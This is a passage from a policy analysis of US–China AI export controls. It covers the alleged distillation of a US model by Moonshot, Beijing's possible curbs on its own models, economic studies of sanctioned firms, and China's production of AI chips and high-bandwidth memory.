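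On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several routes of access to avoid detection, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Officials also threatened an investigation and sanctions. In April, the State Department had told embassies to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot.

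China's government replied on the day Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since the ministry treats the charge of distillation as slander while presenting distillation as common practice.

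Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access to Fable 5 before K3 came out, because Fable was on general release only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. That is very little time to build a model of K3's size around another model's answers. It is enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, which developers use to improve a model they have already built, and Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3. Both governments could be describing the same events, in which Moonshot built most of K3 itself and then improved it with Fable's answers without Anthropic's consent.

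If the accusation is true, it reflects poorly on access rules, because a determined company gained access while Anthropic's ownership test was in force and China was an unsupported region. Monitoring how customers use a model is of limited help when a single customer using several accounts and intermediaries looks like several ordinary customers.

Sanctions could cut Moonshot off from American suppliers and customers and deter the next developer, but they could not retrieve weights already published. They could also hurt Americans, depending on how officials wrote them. The Chinese ministry said that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how the Trump administration tried to separate the issues by defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot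 of theft. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to K3, which is an open-weight model and allegedly the product of that theft.

### Beijing considers limits of its own

China could cut off foreign access to its own models. In the month before 8 July, its Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as offences under the national security law, and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

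The sources did not know when or whether the limits would take effect, and two said they might cover only future models. Proposals from a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts hint at what the limits could look like. Participants proposed that developers of basic open tools file a simple notice, that more advanced technology go through a security review, and that the most sensitive models stay unpublished or inside China. This resembles 4E091 in its focus on frontier models but differs greatly on open weights, which the American rule exempted and the Chinese proposal would bar some developers from publishing.

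Beijing was already tightening control elsewhere. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. But K3 came out just over a week after the Reuters report, with a promise of open weights, so whatever officials were considering had not stopped the most prominent Chinese release of the summer. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, because open models have won Chinese developers foreign users they might never have reached by selling access from servers in China. A ban would send those users back to American suppliers.

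There is also suspicion of American AI tools in China. Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

### What users do when access is uncertain

The easiest response is to keep a second supplier ready. During the June withdrawal, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that sent requests to the suspended models and prepare to reroute them. The requests could go to another Anthropic model or to one from OpenAI. This protects a customer against an order aimed at specific models, as the June order was. It would not help against an order covering all American frontier models, which a foreign government planning for the worst will consider.

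Open weights protect against both. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese models have made "big inroads globally" since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in 2025, thanks to low prices and rising quality. It is unclear how much of this growth comes from fear of a cut-off. The nearly 200 American start-ups can't have been fleeing American export controls, and price is enough to explain their choice. Their number also comes from a ministry arguing its own position, and it reflects the size of a lobbying effort rather than a share of the market. A company in Jakarta or São Paulo may be motivated by both price and fear of a cut-off, but its download doesn't show which.

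Whatever the motive, publishing a model makes its users less dependent on the developer. A company that runs a published model on its own machines can keep using it after any later ban, American or Chinese, but it would no longer get better versions. If Beijing cut off foreign access to China's newest models, foreigners would still have K3 or something similar, but it would become outdated. Because models improve so fast, a government that had built its services around Chinese open weights would soon have to find another publisher, pay for American access or train its own model.

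Users also still need hardware to run the model. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy fills about twenty of them, before counting working memory. Compression can halve that number. Twenty H200s come to roughly 316,000 TPP, under 3% of the volume of compute that triggers the November rule on data centres, and most governments and large companies can afford them. Serving a whole country takes many copies. Users who choose open weights to avoid depending on Anthropic or OpenAI will mostly run them on Nvidia's chips, or rent machines from an American cloud company, unless they have replaced those suppliers too.

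A national model is the most expensive response and, in theory, gives a government the most control. The government can pay to train one from scratch, which takes a large cluster for months, or adapt published weights to its own language and laws for a small fraction of the cost. Many more countries can adapt weights, but the resulting model owes most of its capabilities to a foreign developer, and the country needs new weights from abroad when the next generation arrives. Only training from scratch replaces the foreign supplier, and it requires accelerators that Washington licenses.

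## Why would losing access lead anyone to build a parallel stack?

The argument that controls split the AI stack has five steps. A government cuts off access to a chip, a machine or a model, or buyers begin to think it might. Buyers then count that risk against the foreign product. Some switch to local suppliers whose products they would otherwise have rejected as worse. Those suppliers use the extra revenue, and the faults that new customers find, to improve their products. Eventually the local products are good enough that buyers keep them even if the foreign supply comes back.

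Any of these steps can fail. Buyers may hoard foreign goods instead of switching, local suppliers may lack the machines to fill the orders, and customers who accept a product in an emergency may drop it afterwards.

### A buyer's choice, in invented numbers

Suppose a company is choosing between a foreign AI accelerator and a local one. All the figures in this example are invented. Losing the foreign supply would cost the company $100 million. Choosing the local chip costs an extra $28 million, because it is slower, uses more power and forces the company to rewrite software. The company gains by switching when:

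chance of a cut-off × cost of a cut-off > extra cost of the local chip

If the chance of losing access is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, and the company buys the foreign chip. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss is $30 million, and the local chip works out $2 million cheaper, even though neither chip has changed.

Suppose four other companies would lose just as much from a cut-off but have more software to rewrite, so the local chip would cost them an extra $31 million, $34 million, $37 million and $40 million. Even at 30%, none of them would switch alone. But if each new customer lowers the extra cost by $3 million for everyone else, because the supplier fixes faults and more software becomes available, the first company's switch reduces the second company's extra cost to $28 million, so it switches too. The third company's extra cost has then fallen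 by $6 million, also to $28 million, so it switches, and the fourth and fifth follow in the same way.

A government can start the same cascade without any foreign threat by paying buyers to switch. It can also order them to switch, in which case the buyers bear the cost.

| Chance of a cut-off | What the risk is worth to each buyer | Subsidy per buyer that starts the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | just over $23 million |
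| 20% | $20 million | just over $8 million |
| 30% | $30 million | none |

Foreign controls therefore make a country's own industrial policy cheaper. In this example, a rise in the risk from 5% to 20% cuts the subsidy bill by almost two thirds.

The last step of the chain is harder to reach. After all five companies have switched, the local chip still costs them between $16 million and $28 million extra. If the chance of a cut-off drops back to 5%, they will all return to the foreign chip, unless switching back is expensive, the local chip keeps improving, or their government stops them.

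*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalises the argument. In the model, a dominant country's power over a foreign company depends on how much worse off the company would be without access. Other governments anticipate the threat and reduce that loss by subsidising home alternatives and restricting foreign ones. In the simplest version, about financial services, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences. The economists present this as a deliberately stark illustration.

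Two of their other results matter more for AI. First, a supplier's power falls faster than its market share. A supplier that slips from 95% of a market to 85% loses much of its power, because the extra 10% now sold by others gives a medium-sized country an alternative. Second, a dominant country can gain by binding itself to coerce less, since other countries then have less reason to stop relying on it.

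Such a promise works only if others believe it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the legal authority behind it remained intact. About a year later, the order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The theory also assumes that the dominant country wants something its target can concede, which isn't true when a control is meant to preserve a lead.

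### From fear to orders

Buyers act on the risk of losing access even while they still have it. In April 2018 the United States restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The next year the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 analysis of the chipmaking equipment industry by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

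When BIS restricts a Chinese company, its US suppliers tend to cut ties with other Chinese customers too. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared US companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. In the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not targeted, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that BIS would list more companies, or that a customer would pass their goods on to a listed one. So even a Chinese company that has never been listed has reason to expect a cut-off.

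But a buyer who fears losing access can also stockpile. Between 2016 and 2024, the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere, even as the controls tightened. CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese factories were buying ahead of the next round of controls. Until it runs out, a stockpile reduces the harm from a cut-off and so delays the switch to local suppliers.

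A lost American sale doesn't automatically go to a local company, either. The listed Chinese companies in the New York Fed study replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed, but their existing suppliers from third countries also earned more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that US chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with China, while South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. Washington's pressure on allies to adopt similar controls closes off some of these alternatives, but where it does, only Chinese suppliers are left.

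CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* has the best evidence that controls bring local suppliers new customers. For decades, Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 35% in 2025, although Rhodium Group's estimate is closer to 25%.

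Many Chinese buyers would apparently switch from local chips back to Nvidia's if the choice were theirs. Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and Chinese companies wanted it. But hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved their import, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought some in October.

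Jensen Huang has argued that American sales keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology. He seems to be right about the customers, but Beijing decides what they may import. If Beijing expects Washington to reverse its policy again, it has good reason to restrict foreign chips so that Chinese suppliers stay in business. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia itself ended the sales in November, which probably gave Beijing more reason to do so.

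### What happened to the companies

Most of the economic studies cover controls that are older or broader than those on AI chips. Their results look contradictory unless one separates the companies that lost access from those that sell them substitutes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, study a 2007 rule that required licences for certain goods if they were destined for military use in China. BIS's draft covered 77 product categories, but it dropped 18 of them after a review. The economists compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Using data up to 2013, they found that:

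- imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap;
- the importers' R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%;
- Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more patent applications in related technologies.

The last figure reflects a small absolute increase of 0.07 patent applications per supplier a year, from a base of about 0.02, or some 90 a year across 1,321 suppliers. The tax records linking suppliers to customers begin only in 2014, so the sample may include companies that won their customers after the rule by inventing a substitute. When the economists matched the importers more closely, the rise in patents persisted, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The importers' sales were also 3.4% lower than the comparison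 group's.

BIS's Entity List is harsher because it isolates a named company instead of withholding particular products. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared listed Chinese companies with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. But Chinese companies' patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields.

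Listed companies also shrink. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It finds no significant effect on solvency and concludes that listing generally doesn't put companies out of business. But its sample of 149 listed companies includes only those with at least three years of data after listing, so any that collapsed sooner would be missing.

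Studies disagree about how much listed companies spend on research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that R&D intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after listing, while *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase between 2015 and 2022. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang), which uses data for 2010 to 2017, finds that innovation suffered at first and that companies later put more money into their own research. The way R&D intensity is calculated may explain part of the disagreement. It usually means research spending divided by revenue, so a company that loses 14% of its revenue and keeps its research budget unchanged shows a rise of about 16%.

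Companies that lose access tend to get smaller, while those that can supply a substitute do more research. This fits the argument, which depends on the suppliers. The response isn't unique to China. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds that when China limited rare-earth exports in 2010, the industries most exposed increased their rare-earth-related innovation. But producing patents is much easier than building a working accelerator. The 2007 rule also covered goods that made up only about 6% of China's imports from the United States, so its targets could still buy most of the foreign machinery they needed to develop substitutes.

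The controls also cost American sellers money. In the New York Fed study, suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% on average after a customer was added to an export-control list, a loss of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and they did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

Chip companies have fared better than that suggests. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 of them and found that those affected by the October 2022 controls raised R&D spending by 68% over two years, against 27% for the rest. The affected companies were also the ones selling into the AI boom, so the controls are unlikely to have caused the difference. Still, anyone building a parallel stack has to catch up with competitors that have raised their R&D spending, which keeps the extra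 cost of the local product high.

### What would China have done without the controls?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. A government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and large-scale state funding began in 2014. In September 2015 the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial strategy, set deadlines for Chinese lithography machines, with immersion DUV due before 2025 and EUV before 2030.

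Export controls don't appear to have set off a boom in China's equipment industry. According to CSIS, R&D spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and built a formidable electric car industry without American export controls to spur it.

However, Chinese chipmakers have long struggled to find willing customers. China put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips after 2014 and aimed to meet 70% of domestic demand with its own chips by the end of 2025. It met about 30% that year, even though three years of broad export controls had also pushed buyers toward domestic chips.

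The CSIS paper on localisation concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not. The earlier CSIS paper accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies want local equipment more, but says this doesn't prove that the controls sped up its development. The papers disagree less than they seem to, because one relies mainly on what customers bought and the other on what toolmakers spent on research. Customers changed what they bought after the controls, while toolmakers' research spending was already growing about as fast as it could.

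My best guess would be worthless without a comparison, and solar power offers one.

 

The world still shares one supply chain for solar panels, and Chinese companies lead it. Without export controls, Chinese suppliers would probably have taken over much of the market for older chips, as they did in solar, while China's AI labs kept buying chips from Nvidia and its best chip factories kept buying equipment from ASML. That would have made other countries more dependent on China, but it would not have produced two AI stacks.

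### Wanting a substitute and making one

Buyers may want a local product that no local supplier can make. A Chinese factory cannot get a Chinese EUV machine this year, however much it fears being cut off. Since 2022 the controls have also denied Chinese toolmakers American components and expertise, so the same policy increases demand for substitutes and makes them harder to produce. Earlier controls set back Chinese flash memory and smartphone chip design, at least for a time.

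How far losing access leads to a local replacement therefore depends on the layer of the stack. A 2024 Bernstein Research review cited by CSIS found that China was likely to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of each segment predicted progress better than the controls did. Where a local product is already close to matching the foreign one, as with etching tools or AI models, a modest push can be enough to produce a replacement. In lithography, the push mostly leads to stockpiling, smuggling and very long research programmes.

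Defenders of the controls can accept all this and still think that delaying China is worthwhile, even if a split follows. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that the US designed the controls to slow and reduce China's progress at the frontier, not to end it, and that compute is now China's main constraint.

The value of the delay depends on its length and on how the leading country uses it. In lithography it could last into the late 2030s, but Chinese models trail American ones by months. Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix security flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But Clayton and colleagues' result about market share implies that much of the leverage disappears once a substitute has taken even a small part of the market. A government that may later want to trade access for safety inspections has to weigh the delay it gets now against the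 bargaining power it will lose.

### Separating controls from industrial policy

To separate the effects of American controls from those of Chinese industrial policy, researchers need cases in which only one changed. The 18 products that BIS dropped in 2007 come close, provided Beijing's own policies did not favour the controlled goods. A similar study for AI could compare chipmaking tools that receive similar Chinese subsidies but face different American controls.

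Adjusting for subsidies would remove part of the controls' effect, because Beijing may pay out more in response to tighter controls from Washington. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that government subsidies were one of the ways listing raised research spending.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared phrases to measure how much Chinese inventors draw on American science over time. A series like this can reveal whether a trend began with the state plans or with the controls. But YMTC started replacing American technology before any significant control applied to it, so a study that uses October 2022 as its starting point would count some of the effect of fear of future controls as an existing trend.

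Tariffs may have caused some of the technological divergence that people blame on export controls. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) finds that US tariffs on Chinese goods reduced Chinese companies' R&D and made their patents less similar to American ones, while sanctions had no significant effect in the period it covers.

In the 2007 case, the rise in innovation came mainly from private companies, which suggests that they were doing more than obeying the state. But *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds a stronger effect among state-owned companies. The most direct test would be for Beijing to let companies import H200s freely. Any that still chose Chinese accelerators would be doing so because of quality, price or fear of another cut-off, rather than because their government had left them no choice.

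## How far has China built a separate stack?

Chinese companies now supply most of the AI accelerators sold in China, but Chinese labs still train their best models mainly on Nvidia's. China looks closest to independence by number of chips sold, further from it by computing power, and further still considering where the memory and chipmaking machines came from.

### Chips sold and computing power

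In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm IDC. They imply a market of about 2.0 million chips. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier.

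In 2025, Nvidia had 55% of a market of about 4 million chips and Chinese companies had 41%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Two million chips in half a year is the same pace, so Chinese suppliers have been replacing Nvidia's chips in a market that hasn't grown in units. TrendForce, which measures AI servers, puts foreign suppliers' share lower, at 34% in 2025 and a forecast 21% in 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). The two firms' estimates differ on how much of the market Nvidia has left, but both show it losing share quickly.

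Chip counts don't reflect differences in computing power. Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide but as much as two thirds of the computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts the chips China had acquired up to early 2026 in this way.

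| Chip or maker | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 | 0.17 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 | 0.13 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |

Nvidia's B200, which Washington does not let it sell to China, is worth about 2.5 H100s, or some 17 of T-Head's chips.

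*IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and the newer B300. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would add up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were as weak as the H20, or 1.7 million if all were B200s. Nvidia's revenue suggests most were weaker chips, though it may not include smuggled ones. Its less advanced products recently earned $2.4 billion a quarter in China, and at that rate 678,000 chips in half a year would have cost about $7,000 each, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. Huawei's 572,000 chips probably come to about 335,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei may already sell more computing power inside China than Nvidia.

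Sales figures overstate China's independence because they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, about 14% of what the leading chip designers have produced. Of these, 1.03 million are rented in overseas data centres, 904,000 are Chinese-designed, 460,000 were legally imported and 452,000 were smuggled. On these figures, Chinese designers supply about a third of the compute that Chinese companies use. The ranges are wide, at 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total and 600,000 to 1.8 million for the rented chips. A separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total.

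China's AI chip output is tiny compared with Nvidia's worldwide output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, which puts Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei's production would grow fivefold over those years. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1% to 2% from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. That estimate compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's, which explains at least part of the difference.

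Peak speed exaggerates the gap when chips are used to run finished models. A chip doing this spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of a B300 and, on Epoch AI's guess at its price, costs half as much. Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 generate text 50% to 150% faster than the H20, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Chinese companies have a serious local option for running a chatbot for millions of users, but a much poorer one for training the next frontier model.

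### Making the chips

Huawei relies on SMIC to manufacture its processors. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) compares N+3's density to that of N6, an older TSMC process, but finds it behind modern processes in performance and efficiency. Matching N6's density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is still a considerable achievement.

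SMIC makes its most advanced chips by exposing each wafer many times on DUV machines, which slows production and raises costs. For now, the factories that make China's substitute for Nvidia's chips depend on machines from ASML. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is a further problem. It falls as chips get larger, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre smartphone processors work. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI processors working. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in the Ascend 910C would work, and about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre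 pieces in this year's Ascend 950. Because the 70% is an assumption, the comparison between sizes is more reliable than the percentages themselves. That comparison offers a good reason for Huawei's decision to make the pieces smaller, even though each then holds less circuitry.

Factory capacity is also short. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and the company told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter it earned a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). That figure doesn't measure accelerator production, because SMIC also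 makes many other chips, including older products. Its co-chief executive attributed the record to faster-than-expected demand for AI-related chips such as memory and controller chips.

The November 2026 rule will probably lengthen the queue, since it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. Biren says it has already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, while Iluvatar and Enflame say they are working with Chinese suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Investors were less confident, and shares in Biren, Iluvatar and another designer, MetaX, fell to their lowest since the companies went public.

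### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei even more than SMIC's capacity does. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips probably comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, which Chinese makers can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
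| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, about a third use foreign memory, and half use no HBM. Huawei sells the version without HBM for processing the user's prompt, the first stage of answering a request, because this stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. They rest partly on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

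Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. A dismantled Ascend 910C contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Much of the "domestic" compute in ChinaTalk's total therefore came from chips made in Taiwan and South Korea.

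Huawei's output will soon depend heavily on the memory maker CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT has money to spend, because a worldwide memory shortage and its own expansion lifted its third-quarter revenue to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times what it was a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Yet if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise that share to only about 11%.

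On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes today.

Huawei is betting on packaging, the step in which a manufacturer joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. It plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without shrinking them. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

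Huawei will start by stacking circuitry in phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, much denser circuitry in 2028. Huawei may move faster than planned. In September it brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But Epoch AI expects the 960 generation to use the same SMIC process as this year's chips, so an earlier launch won't get Huawei past its manufacturing limits.

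### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, has tried both training and running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run for its R2 model on them, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's software platform, CANN. It optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). This is good evidence that a strong model can run on Chinese hardware, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on it.

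Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and a slow connection or a software fault can hold up all of them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per copy, and if one copy fails the others carry on. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, so the engineers who know the hardware best can do it. Other labs mostly choose Nvidia when they can. Nvidia still dominates frontier training in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

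Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD system, due late this year, links up to 8,192 chips on its fastest network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Unlike Nvidia's rack, Huawei's system can't let every chip communicate with every other at full speed, so its performance depends on whether the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this one works.

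Huawei's CANN came out in 2018, 11 years after CUDA, and remains far less mature. It could improve quickly if more labs use it, because Huawei can fix the problems they report. The argument for a parallel stack depends on this feedback between customers and suppliers, which has only begun. China's other chip designers may weaken this feedback by dividing the customers among them. Moore Threads has its own platform, called MUSA, and Alibaba and Cambricon are developing other designs, so a developer may have to adapt the same model to several of them. Alibaba and Tencent also compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it for chips.

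Huawei is making its chips more like Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the style of programming CUDA uses, and Huawei is connecting its chips to PyTorch and other widely used developer tools. Industry analysts quoted by Zhang see Chinese developers turning to compatibility layers, which let existing code run on domestic chips. If this works, programs will move more easily between the American and Chinese stacks, while the underlying hardware becomes harder for Washington to control.

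### What happened when Washington reopened sales

The United States began considering H200 exports case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings, none of them had bought any by mid-May. 劉 (2026) notes in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* that Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow.

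The two governments also set conditions that no buyer could meet at the same time. American regulators required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. The hundreds of thousands of H200s stranded in Hong Kong in November were one result.

Beijing had reason to distrust Washington's offer to allow H200 sales. Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to comply with American rules, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. Washington blocked it anyway in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, and three months later said it would allow sales again. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings suggests that Beijing expected Washington to block the H200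 too once Chinese labs relied on it.

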